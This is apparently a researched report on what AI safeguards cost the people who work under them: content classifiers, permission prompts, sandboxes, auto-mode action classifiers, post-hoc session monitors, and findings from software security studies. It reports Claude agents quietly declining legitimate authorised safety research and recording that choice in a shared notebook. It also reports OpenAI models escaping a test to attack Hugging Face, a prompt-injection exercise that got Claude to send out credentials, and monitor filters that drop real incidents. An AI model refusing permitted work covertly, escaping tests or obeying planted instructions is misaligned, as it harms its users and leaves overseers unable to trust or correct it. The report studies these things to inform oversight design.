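| False-block rate | 30% | 0.05% | 0.35% |
| False blocks per day | 180 | 30 | 210 |
| Time lost per person per day | 3 hours | 18 seconds | 2.1 minutes |

The lab loses about 0.4% of its working time, which its managers might well accept. But the biosecurity team loses more than a third of its day and accounts for 86% of the lab's total loss. The team would give up and use a weaker model, or go back to doing the work by hand, rather than spend three hours a day rewording questions. The loss would then depend on how much the better model had been helping.

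Coding agents add to the problem for security teams because an agent may make hundreds of requests in one task. If the filter wrongly blocked 1% of an agent's requests, and the blocks were independent, a task with 100 requests would have a 63% chance of at least one interruption. Real blocks tend to cluster in certain tasks, so some tasks would run smoothly and others would fail repeatedly. If the system sends blocked requests to a weaker model, the agent can continue, but the result may be worse.

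More accurate classifiers would help most of these people, but some staff need answers that a filter would correctly flag as dangerous. To train their classifiers, for example, Sharma and colleagues had a helpful-only model write harmful questions and answers about weapons. A perfect filter would block those answers, as well as the ones staff need when they test how much a model could help an attacker. Greater accuracy won't solve this problem, so a lab has to exempt such staff or stop doing the work.

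### The defenders at Hugging Face

In July 2026, customer safeguards hindered the response to an emergency at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The company discovered that an AI agent was attacking its systems with tens of thousands of automated actions. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the attackers turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a test.

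Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that Hugging Face's security team first tried to investigate the attack with a leading American model, which the company has not named, but the model's safeguards stopped them. Hugging Face said such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker." The team switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model from Z.ai that anyone can download, and used it to analyse more than 17,000 log entries the attackers had left.

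A filter would fail here because the logs of an attack contain the attacker's commands and malicious code. A classifier that detects such content will flag it whether the user is planning a break-in or responding to one. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that defenders also risk having their accounts flagged during an incident.

Delangue has a commercial interest in the story because Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and Delangue has opposed restrictions on them before. Hugging Face also hasn't said how much time the refusals cost. The switch may have been fairly quick. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* notes that the team could also run GLM 5.2 on its own machines, so it didn't have to send stolen credentials or sensitive logs to an outside company. SANS, which trains security professionals, concludes that defenders should test a suitable open-weight model before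 they need one.

A lab could take that precaution too, but its security staff would give up more. Forlini cites reporting that GLM 5.2 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so it was a good substitute for Hugging Face to use. Anthropic's own staff would give up Mythos 5, which the company says is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. An estimate of average lost productivity would also miss most of the harm from a delay during an attack, when a few hours could do far more damage than their share of the year's working time would suggest.

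### The agents that quietly declined

The other case happened inside a lab and involved no classifier. In a controlled safety experiment, Anthropic had Claude agents look for new kinds of training data that could make a model misaligned. As Zvi recounts from the company's August 2026 Risk Report, the agents were willing to improve existing methods but not to invent new ones. Anthropic found out three days later, when someone read the agents' notebook.

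One agent worried that the task amounted to helping data get past safety monitoring. It recognised that the research was legitimate but still decided to only refine known techniques, and it recorded that decision in the shared notebook. Other agents read the note and did the same. The automated scores still looked normal, and the first sign of trouble was that progress seemed slow.

Zvi is not sure that Anthropic should want Claude to do this work without hesitation, because methods for making models misaligned are dangerous in the wrong hands. That concern is reasonable for customers, who could easily claim to be safety researchers. It is less convincing for a lab's own controlled experiment, although an agent may have no good way to confirm that it is in one. Zvi and Anthropic agree that Claude's silence was a problem, and Zvi argues that if Claude was going to refuse, it should have said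 so.

The researchers lost up to three days of searching for new methods because the agents did not refuse openly, though the agents' other work may have been of some use. An open refusal might have delayed the researchers by only a few minutes. Anthropic couldn't have prevented the loss by switching off the classifiers, because the reluctance came from the model itself. A helpful-only model might have done the task, and so might an ordinary model with better evidence that the work was authorised.

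### Counting false blocks among staff

AI labs could measure much of this. Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that false positives were inevitable and that its offline monitoring would let it estimate how often they happened. It could presumably do the same for employees whose requests go through the filters. Almost all of those requests are legitimate, so even a simple count of blocks for each team would be close to the number of false positives.

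That count would still miss silent refusals like those of the Claude agents, as well as requests that people have stopped making. A virologist who learns that the best model won't discuss viruses will soon stop asking it, and the recorded number of blocks will fall even though the virologist is no better off.

A shadow deployment would avoid the second problem. The lab would run the customer classifiers on exempt staff's requests for a month without blocking anything, and record which requests the classifiers would have stopped. Cunningham and colleagues have already done this with customer traffic, and their system used little compute.

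## What do permission prompts, sandboxes and monitors cost people who work with coding agents?

Asking a person to approve each action takes far more time than the other common ways of supervising a coding agent, and it catches few dangerous commands. Sandboxes and automatic checks remove most of the interruptions, but they can hinder work on shared systems. Monitoring sessions afterwards barely slows anyone down, though it uses computing power and some of reviewers' time. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code and relies on it for its own research.

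### Approving each action by hand

At launch, Claude Code could read files but had to ask permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Most of its users are developers, who can usually tell whether a command is safe. But they may face dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day, and nearly all the commands are harmless.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. Most prompts are routine, so people would approve most of them even if they read each one carefully. However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan gives them more to disagree with, but the gap is large enough to suggest they read individual prompts less carefully. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue, meaning that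 the more prompts people see, the less attention they give each one.

Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Developers may do better in real work, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake. But the low stakes don't explain why the refusal rate fell as testers saw more prompts.

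Suppose a researcher gets 100 permission prompts in an eight-hour day and spends 30 seconds on each. With these invented numbers, the prompts take 50 minutes, or about 10% of the day. That doesn't count the effect of broken concentration or the agent's idle time.

The idle time matters most for long tasks. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m. and let it run until 5 a.m. It produced three pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). If the agent had needed approval for each command, it would have stopped at the first prompt after Zhou went to bed. Anthropic published the story to promote its product, so it is better evidence that such runs are possible than that they usually go well.

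Many people avoid the permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks entirely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) acknowledged that a majority of users automatically approved code changes and simple commands. The company also thought that human review of the remaining commands was weak, probably because reviewers almost never found anything malicious.

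The prompts therefore reduce productivity by less than my invented 10% for people who have found ways to skip them, but those people also get less protection. A lab that forced its researchers to answer every prompt would suffer the full productivity loss, and the test results suggest that it would still miss most dangerous commands.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. This takes less time than answering every prompt, but it requires someone to notice when the agent goes off course. Anthropic expects noticing this to get harder as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

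### What a sandbox prevents people from doing

Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code lets the agent read files and write inside the project folder, but blocks network access by default. Within those limits, the agent works largely without interruption. Anthropic found that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. In the invented example, the researcher would get 16 prompts a day instead of 100 and spend eight minutes on them instead of 50.

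The lack of network access causes most of the trouble. An agent without it can still edit code and run tests on the researcher's own machine, but it can't install a software package, look up documentation online, download a dataset or send an experiment to a computing cluster. AI researchers run many of their experiments on shared clusters, so a strict sandbox would block much of what they want an agent to do.

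People can open particular connections from a sandbox, but they have to maintain them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. By February 2026 Anthropic was running some of its own autonomous agents in sandboxes that could reach a list of approved websites and some internal tools. This would suit a team that uses the same tools every day, but a team that tries new ones every week would keep having to wait for someone to change the limits.

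Sandboxes can also break. Anthropic's agent for office work, Claude Cowork, originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so it stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the part that plans and talks to the user outside the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside. It also moved out some connections to local tools, which had been breaking when the virtual machine updated. If a lab ran all its agents in one kind of sandbox, a similar startup failure could stop a large part of its research at once, whereas a false block usually holds up one task.

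This is a drawback, but a sandbox gives protection that the other methods can't. In February 2026, as an exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting instructions into Claude Code. The instructions contained ordinary setup steps and, hidden among them, a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that checks what the user wants would have found nothing unusual, because the request came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on access to files and network connections would have reliably stopped the attack.

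A sandbox can also make people more productive than other controls would, because a lab can let a well-contained agent run unattended. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. It says it would have rejected this outright a year earlier, and that the access has made its developers more productive. An estimate of how much a sandbox slows people down should compare working in it with working under the access the lab would otherwise allow, which may be much less than unlimited.

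### Letting a classifier approve actions

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier replaces the person who clicks "approve". Some actions skip the classifier, including reading files and editing code inside the project, since people can review and undo those edits later. The classifier checks most other actions before they run, such as shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

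The classifier works in two stages. First, a model gives a quick yes or no, erring toward blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It mainly judges whether the user authorized an action and how much damage the action could do, whereas filters on dangerous subjects look for topics such as pathogens.

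Anthropic tested the system on its own employees' work, and later on the dangerous commands from its study of testers. An outside team from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich also tested it and got much worse results, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

| What the classifier had to judge | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
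|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic staff | 0.4% | – |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what Anthropic staff wanted | – | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | – | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the study of testers | – | 11% |
| 253 actions in the outside team's operations tasks | 19.8% | 81% |

The 0.4% false-block rate is especially useful here because it comes from a lab's own staff. At that rate, about 40 in 10,000 actions are falsely blocked. The first stage alone would have falsely blocked about 850, so the second stage makes a big difference to whether people can work with the system.

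Each false block is also a fairly minor disruption. The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way. It usually finds one, so the researcher may never notice the block. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would hit one false block in every 250 checked actions on average.

False blocks are more likely to stop very long tasks. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and prompts a person for instructions. If it is running with no one to prompt, it shuts down. At the average rate of false blocks, an agent would reach 20 after about 5,000 checked actions, though clusters of blocks would stop some runs much sooner.

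People also have to give more exact instructions. In one case in Anthropic's incident log, a researcher told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is designed to block such a deletion, because the job might belong to someone else. The researcher then has to specify which job to cancel, which takes a few seconds and may save a colleague's experiment.

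The 17% miss rate is based on only nine misses, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says this is an improvement for people who skip permission checks but arguably worse for those who carefully review every action. The later study suggests that few people review every action carefully.

The outside team's much higher rates come from tasks it designed to be difficult. It asked an agent to clean up old code branches, cancel jobs, restart services and delete stored files, and it varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. Such situations are much rarer in ordinary coding, but the engineers who look after a lab's clusters face them all the time and should expect many more false blocks than the 0.4% average. As with the filters on biology, most of the lost productivity could fall on a small group.

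The outside team tested an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since its first version. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote artificial attacks against the classifier, and Anthropic then gave it more information about the code and systems it was protecting. Its miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic didn't say whether false blocks also became more common.

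### Does auto mode make people faster?

The new default very likely saves time compared with permission prompts. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. If that ratio held in the invented example, the researcher's 100 interruptions would fall to about 11, and the time lost would fall from 50 minutes to less than six.

Anthropic also found that, among its business customers who had adopted Claude Code, people using auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests. I wouldn't treat this as the effect of auto mode, because people who use coding agents heavily have the most reason to turn it on. Pull requests are also a rough measure of research output, since a good experiment may need very little new code.

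The classifier can also save research time. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, which are groups of running programs on a cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Preventing one such accident could save more time than many false blocks waste.

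The evidence for the same benefit among customers is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and looked for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, at the level of deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. People may choose manual approval for their riskier work, which could account for some of the difference.

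Some people go back to approving actions themselves when a mistake would do serious damage. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, does so when an agent works directly on live infrastructure. When Claude reviews other people's code, Zhou checks each review before it goes out. Anthropic also recommends human review for high-stakes changes. Approval fatigue should be less of a problem in these cases, because people see fewer prompts and have a good reason to read them.

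Auto mode became the default for individual and small-team customers in August 2026 and is also the default for all use of Claude Code inside Anthropic. Requiring Anthropic's staff to use the customer version of this safeguard would therefore have almost no further effect on their productivity. A lab whose researchers currently run agents with no checks would lose a little time to false blocks and to waiting for each check.

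### Reading the sessions afterwards

OpenAI disclosed in March 2026 that its monitor for internal coding agents covered 99.9% of their traffic. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company's most powerful model at the time, and the system sent more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

Over five months, this produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from tens of millions of sessions, or about seven a day and at most one per 10,000 sessions. If someone spent half an hour investigating each alert, that would take a little over three hours a day across the entire company. The agent's user would usually not be involved.

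Anthropic needed a lot of filtering to keep the human work this small. In February 2026, its first-stage monitor flagged about 10,000 cases a week. Reviewing each one for five minutes would have taken about 21 full-time employees. Instead, a second model removed common kinds of false alarm and summarized the rest. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full sessions a week.

By April the number of sessions people read each week had risen to about 50. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes two first-stage monitors. One read only the agent's output, including its reasoning, while the other also read the material the agent had received. Each flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it covered. The next stage discarded 95% of the second monitor's flags, and the system then chose the most worrying of the rest for researchers to see.

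This filtering also discards some real problems. Zvi calculates from Anthropic's August Risk Report that the second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185. In two cases, it also lost most of the true positives. A cut that large would reduce 10,000 false alarms to about 54, close to the number of sessions that Anthropic's researchers read each week. The comparison mixes figures from different months, but it helps explain why Anthropic accepts such a severe filter.

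How much the missed problems matter depends on whether the model repeats the behavior. Suppose the system passes on only 40% of real problems, and an agent does the same harmful thing five times. If each case has an independent chance of being passed on, a person has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one. Zvi worries that the misses may not be random. If the second stage always discards the same kind of problem, repetition won't help.

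Anthropic's April report describes two occasions on which Claude Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on the company's clusters. The first stage flagged both incidents, but neither reached a reviewer, probably because the second stage concentrated on more catastrophic risks. Someone who had lost an experiment would consider such incidents worth reporting. A lab could have the second stage pass more sessions to reviewers, but its researchers would then spend more time reading harmless ones.

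### Computing power and privacy

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how much computing power its monitoring uses. A monitor that reads a session once should generally use much less than the agent did, because it writes only a short verdict. Checking the same session repeatedly uses more. An OpenAI researcher has said that the company runs several different monitors on every session, and Anthropic may run its monitor many times during one long session. A lab short of chips has to take the computing power for monitoring from experiments or from other uses of its models.

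Labs can reduce the work of monitoring by running simple checks first. After the summer's security incidents, for example, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet. The first scan looked for clues such as web addresses and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. That was still far more than people could have read.

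Running costs will probably increase as the labs monitor more of their work. Anthropic's February system mainly covered Claude Code, but the company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier models as agents.

The effect on privacy is harder to measure in hours. In February, a fairly small minority of Anthropic's employees had opted out of monitoring, some because they used Claude Code with customers' data, which required privacy protections that the monitor couldn't yet provide. A lab that made monitoring compulsory would have to build those protections first or stop these employees from using the agent on such data.

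Monitoring also affects staff privacy, and no lab appears to have published a measurement of how much more cautious it makes them. Human reviewers at Anthropic read about 50 sessions a week, so the chance that someone reads any particular session is very small, but people don't always behave as if the chance were small.

### Why checking first causes more delay

A check before an action makes the agent wait every time, even when nothing is wrong. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 checked actions during a seven-hour night and each check takes one second. The checks add 33 minutes, or about 8%, to the run. If a more careful model took a minute per check, the checks would add more than 33 hours. A lab could run the slower model's checks after the session instead, and the agent would lose no time.

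The delay doesn't always waste someone's time. Zhou was asleep while the agent worked, and three pull requests at 5:33 would have been as useful as three at 5:00. The delay matters more when someone is waiting for an answer, or when each experiment depends on the result of the last one. Avoiding such delays is one reason Anthropic lets edits inside a project skip the classifier.

When a check runs before an action, a false alarm interrupts the agent and sometimes the researcher, but when it runs afterwards, a reviewer handles the false alarm while the researcher keeps working. A lab can therefore tolerate many more false alarms from its first-stage monitor than from a classifier that blocks actions, as long as a second stage removes most of them before anyone reads them.

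But Anthropic acknowledges that reviewing actions afterwards is unsuitable for those that can't be reversed. OpenAI's 30 minutes is fast for a human review, yet an agent can publish a secret or delete a training run in seconds. It makes sense to accept some delay before actions like these, and to leave ordinary edits and test runs for the monitor to check later.

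## What do software organisations know about the cost of controls?

Software companies were making people wait for checks long before coding agents existed, and some have measured the delay. At Google, reviewing colleagues' code took about 8% of developers' working time, and the company benefited from it. Approval from outside the team seems to slow work more, and there is little evidence that it prevents failures. Many people work around controls that get in their way. Most of this probably applies to AI labs too, but these studies provide very little evidence about how well a control prevents a rare disaster.

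### Waiting for a colleague's review

In code review, a programmer other than the author reads a proposed change before it enters the shared code. Google requires this for every change. In *Modern Code Review* (2018), Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues studied Google's reviews using logs of about 9 million changes from 2014 to 2016, 12 interviews, and a survey that 44 engineers answered. The median review took under four hours from start to finish. Programmers waited a median of less than an hour for the first comments on a small change, and about five hours on a very large one.

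Code reviews took much longer at other companies than at Google. Sadowski and colleagues cite earlier medians of 14.7 to 19.8 hours for three Microsoft projects and 17.5 hours at the chipmaker AMD. Some of the difference may come from counting nights, when nobody was working. Sadowski and colleagues attribute Google's speed to a culture that expects quick replies and to its use of one reviewer where most other projects had two. Google's changes were also small, with a median of 24 lines. The same review rule can therefore cause several times as much waiting at one company as at another.

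Authors can work on something else while they wait for review, so some of that time is still useful. The reviewers' labour is easier to count. Over five weeks in autumn 2016, Google's developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing, or 8% of a 40-hour week. Dropping the review requirement would free those hours but lose the benefits of review. Catching bugs doesn't seem to be the main benefit, since only two of the 44 engineers said the comments on their latest change had found one. But all 44 considered review valuable, and it helped developers learn parts of the code they hadn't written.

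Some of the waiting in code review is unnecessary. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) identifies two delays, one before a reviewer first responds and one between approval and merging. Merging changes automatically on approval could remove much of the second delay without weakening the check.

The Google figures predate coding agents, which can write changes much faster than people can read them. This could make waits for approval much longer. In a simple queue model where changes arrive at random and one person reviews them, the average time from submission to approval is roughly the review time divided by the share of reviewing time that is free. Suppose a review takes 20 minutes and the reviewer is busy for half the time set aside for reviewing. Authors then wait 40 minutes on average. If agents increase the number of changes by 80%,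 the reviewer is busy for 90% of that time and the average wait rises to 200 minutes.

A lab could avoid the longer queue by having people review more. If they started from Google's 2016 average of 3.2 hours a week, 80% more reviewing would take 5.8 hours. The lab could also let models do some of the reviewing, but those reviews would be only as reliable as the model.

### Approval from outside the team

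Some companies also require a senior manager or a committee, often called a change advisory board, to approve changes before release. The best-known evidence on this comes from DORA, a research programme on software delivery that began in 2015 and was acquired by Google in 2018. Three of its researchers, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, published the main findings in their 2018 book *Accelerate*. The book uses industry surveys conducted between 2014 and 2017, according to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*.

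*Accelerate* found that organisations requiring outside approval for changes took longer to get them to users, released them less often and restored service more slowly after a failure. Their changes failed no less often. The book calls outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all," as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

DORA's 2019 survey had similar results. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* offers an explanation. When approval is slow, teams save up their work and release it in larger batches. More can go wrong in a larger batch, and people have more to search through when something does. DORA recommends that a colleague review each change as it is written, with automated tests to catch faults early.

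This is plausible, but a correlation in survey data can't show that outside approval prevented nothing. Companies sometimes create a board because their releases keep failing, as even Octopus Deploy, which sells release software and criticises such boards, acknowledges. Suppose 20% of one company's changes fail, so it sets up a board and the rate drops to 15%. A second company has always had a 15% failure rate and has never had a board. A survey comparing the two would find no link between boards and failures, even though the board had prevented a quarter of the first company's failures.

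Other differences between companies could explain the slow delivery. Banks and other regulated firms often set up boards to comply with the law, and they may have old systems that are hard to change. Researchers can adjust for these differences only if they measure them. A company could get much better evidence by introducing a board for randomly chosen teams and comparing those teams with the rest.

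Even so, outside approval probably does slow delivery, because waiting for a committee takes time in any kind of company. The data don't establish that it's worse than no approval at all. None of the four measures would show whether a board had stopped an employee from slipping in a fraudulent change. Preventing such changes is one reason companies require a second person's approval, and it may be the main reason for an AI lab worried about sabotage.

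DORA also found that teams performed better when members clearly understood how to get a change approved. A lab that makes researchers apply for restricted models could make its process clearer with little effort by publishing who decides, what evidence they need, and how long decisions usually take.

### Checking only the riskiest changes

DORA lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, because it leaves reviewers with less attention for the dangerous ones. Meta has tried to avoid this mistake during code freezes, when it limits changes to its live systems over weekends and busy shopping periods.

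At first, a release team at Meta decided which code changes could go through, but there were too many for one team. Experts then chose parts of the code to freeze, which also stopped harmless edits such as a new comment in a sensitive file. A filter that blocks nearly every biology question has the same weakness. Meta now uses a statistical model to score each change for its likelihood of causing a severe fault, and delays only those that score above a threshold. The score is based on information such as the size of the change, the author's experience and the file's history.

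Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, tested whether language models could do this better. They took 181,052 changes that one part of Meta made between July and October 2023, 305 of which had caused severe faults. Each model ranked the changes by risk, and the team counted how many of the 305 were in the riskiest 5%, 10% and 50%. A fairly small language model trained on Meta's own code changes and on examples of past faults did best. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

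| Share of changes held back | Faults caught by the existing model | Faults caught by the best language model | Changes held back per fault caught, best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 113 |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 140 |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 335 |

Holding back changes at random would delay 594 for each fault caught, so the model is a big improvement. As the threshold becomes stricter, each additional fault caught means delaying more changes. Holding back 50% of changes instead of 10% would catch another 141 faults but delay about 72,000 more changes, or more than 500 per additional fault. Meta accepts that many delays only at the busiest times of year. On ordinary weekends it holds back 5%, because fewer engineers are around to fix faults.

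Even at the 5% level, more than 99% of the changes held back would have been harmless. Engineers can wait until the freeze ends, often just until Monday, or revise the change to lower its score. Managers can let an urgent change through. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not measure the effect on productivity, though a weekend's delay for one change in 20 sounds tolerable.

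They also tested the language models only on past data. A fault counted as caught if the model would have held back the change that caused it. In practice, the change's author might release the same faulty change on Monday, when more people would at least be available to fix it.

Amazon's Prime Video has a similar plan. The service blocks all changes during live events such as sports broadcasts, according to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026). A model that reads only the changed code found 79% of the risky changes in data from 2024, and 93% of the changes it flagged were risky. The 93% is so far from Meta's figure that the two companies must have used very different definitions of risk or mixes of changes. Prime Video had not yet tried the model during a live event.

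An AI lab could score its coding agents' changes in this way to prevent ordinary breakdowns, but sabotage would be much harder to predict. Meta's training data included 1,981 severe faults, and no lab is likely to have anywhere near that many examples of sabotage. A saboteur could also try to keep the score low, for instance by splitting a harmful change into several small ones.

### Microsoft's limits on its engineers

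Microsoft has probably tightened controls on its own engineers more than any other software company that has publicly described doing so. It began its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, after breaches including one in which Chinese hackers forged access tokens to reach government customers. Computer Weekly (2024) reported that early steps included cutting the life of some access tokens to a week and disabling a common method of connecting to internal code repositories.

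Microsoft says its engineers now have fewer permanent administrator rights and have to request higher access when they need it. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025) reports that they can reach live systems only from locked-down devices, of which the company had issued 98,000 by April 2025. Microsoft has also blocked most direct downloads from public software registries into its development systems. Nearly all changes to production code include a check that a person is present, which could hold up changes from coding agents left running overnight.

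Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) puts the effort on its Secure Future Initiative (SFI) at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months, or about 31,000 years of work. That total covers much more than restrictions on staff, including security features for customers and the removal of old systems. Most of the work only has to be done once. It was still going on in July 2026, when three objectives had reached their target and three more were close, according to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026).

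A lab would most want to know how much the controls continue to slow engineers down, but Microsoft does not appear to have published this. Its *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) comes closest, saying that "engineering sentiment around security" had risen nine points since February 2024. This is mildly reassuring, since engineers who lost hours every day to the new limits would presumably be unhappy about them. But people can come to think that security matters more while also getting less done.

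### Why small burdens add up

A control's effect on productivity depends partly on whether people follow it. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't obey security rules. The employees weighed the effort of complying against the benefits. The budget in the title is the amount of extra work people will accept for the sake of security. Each rule uses up some of it, and when it runs out, people start to skip rules.

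If this is right, a company can't judge each control separately. A rule that takes ten seconds may do no harm in an office with few other rules, but in an office with many it may be the one that exhausts people's patience. People are then more likely to drop the most annoying rule than the least important one. The idea is based on so few interviews that it is more useful as an explanation of behaviour than as a measurable quantity.

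A study at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more relevant to AI labs, because most of its participants had computer science research jobs or training. Steves, Chisnell and colleagues (2014), in *Authentication Diary Study*, asked staff volunteers to record every log-in over the same 24 hours, then interviewed them. A shorter paper on the study, *The Great Authentication Fatigue* (Sasse, Steves and colleagues, 2014), analysed the 23 diaries that arrived on time, 13 of which came from people with this background.

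The 23 participants recorded 528 log-ins, an average of 23 each, and 9.1% of these went wrong, usually because someone mistyped a password. Sasse and colleagues estimated that typing a username and a password that met the rules took ten seconds. At that speed, 23 log-ins take less than four minutes, or under 1% of an eight-hour day.

The participants thought they lost much more time than this because log-ins interrupted their work. Computers locked after 15 minutes without use, and one person described almost having to set a mental timer to go back and type something. Others logged in and then couldn't remember what they had meant to do. Sasse and colleagues cite research suggesting that switching tasks can hurt concentration for the next 20 to 30 minutes. This suggests that four minutes is a serious underestimate, although the time can't be entirely lost, since 23 interruptions of 20 minutes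 each would use up nearly the whole working day.

People's impressions are not a reliable correction. Several participants had expected to log in more often than they did, and some had asked for extra diary forms. A lab that surveyed its researchers about false blocks or permission prompts would probably also get inflated counts, so it should use logs for the counts and interviews for the effects.

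The interviews found losses that logs would not have recorded. Participants saved up tasks that needed the same system and did them together, which delayed some of them. Some refused to have a work laptop because its encryption required an extra log-in, so when these people travelled, colleagues waited days for replies. One person had an idea at home in the evening but left it until the next day because of the effort of logging in. Some said they had not pursued innovative ideas because of "the battle with security". For a research organisation, untried ideas could be a greater loss than the time spent logging in, but they are very hard to count. The study covered 23 volunteers on a single day, so it can show that such losses happen but not how common they are.

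### When staff build their own workarounds

*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed 118 interviews at a large multinational company. The paper uses "shadow security" to mean the measures that employees invent when they care about security but think the official rules are unworkable. One employee copied files to an unencrypted memory stick because it was quicker, then deleted them afterwards. Another learned to have people outside the company rename files so that the security system would let the files through.

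| What employees described | Number out of 118 |
|---|---|
| Security measures blocked their main task | 53 |
| Following the rules made their work slower | 47 |
| They used an unofficial method when blocked | 43 |
| They devised their own solution because IT support or access was slow | 38 |
| They wrote down passwords for rarely used accounts | 37 |
| They or others used a colleague's account | 13 |

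The interviewers didn't ask people to admit to breaking rules, so the real numbers may be higher. But the employees had all answered an advertisement for a security study, and those with complaints may have been more likely to take part.

Carelessness explains little of this. All 118 employees understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Managers often supported the workarounds because they too gave priority to getting the work done. Eight employees said they had reported security problems and felt ignored.

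The shared accounts are the most worrying example for an AI lab. One interviewee described a new team member who waited about four months for access to some systems, used other people's log-ins in the meantime, and left shortly after getting access. If a lab takes weeks to approve access to a less restricted model, a researcher may ask an approved colleague to run the requests. The lab's logs would then show the wrong person's name, so the slow approval would have delayed the researcher and also damaged the monitoring that is supposed to catch misuse.

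A company can make such workarounds technically impossible, but Kirlappos and colleagues warn that this leaves people resentful and less willing to cooperate with other rules. That harm is probably worth accepting to protect a lab's most dangerous systems, but it would outweigh the benefit of a filter that mostly stops harmless questions.

### Unapproved AI tools

Employees now work around restrictions on AI itself. This is common, though estimates vary. In an August 2025 Cybernews survey of 1,003 employed adults in the United States, reported by MarketingProfs, 59% said they used AI tools at work that their employer hadn't approved. Microsoft's *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports that 71% of British employees had done so and 51% did so every week. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports a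 lower estimate from a Lenovo survey of 6,000 people at large companies in 12 countries, between a fifth and a third of whom used AI outside the control of their IT departments.

The questions differed, which explains some of the spread, and several sponsors sell products that they say solve the problem. Fortune (2025) reported on an MIT study which found that employees at over 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of companies had bought subscriptions. But the 90% is a share of companies, and could include those where only some of the staff used such tools.

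The reasons people give for using unapproved tools match the older research. TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026) reports a survey of 2,000 British and American employees by BlackFog, a security company. In it, 60% were willing to take security risks with unapproved tools to work faster or meet deadlines, and 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without oversight if there was no approved option. As in the older research, managers tolerate the practice. In the Cybernews survey, 57% said their direct manager knew about the unapproved tools and supported their use, and Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports that 93% of executives and senior managers used such tools themselves.

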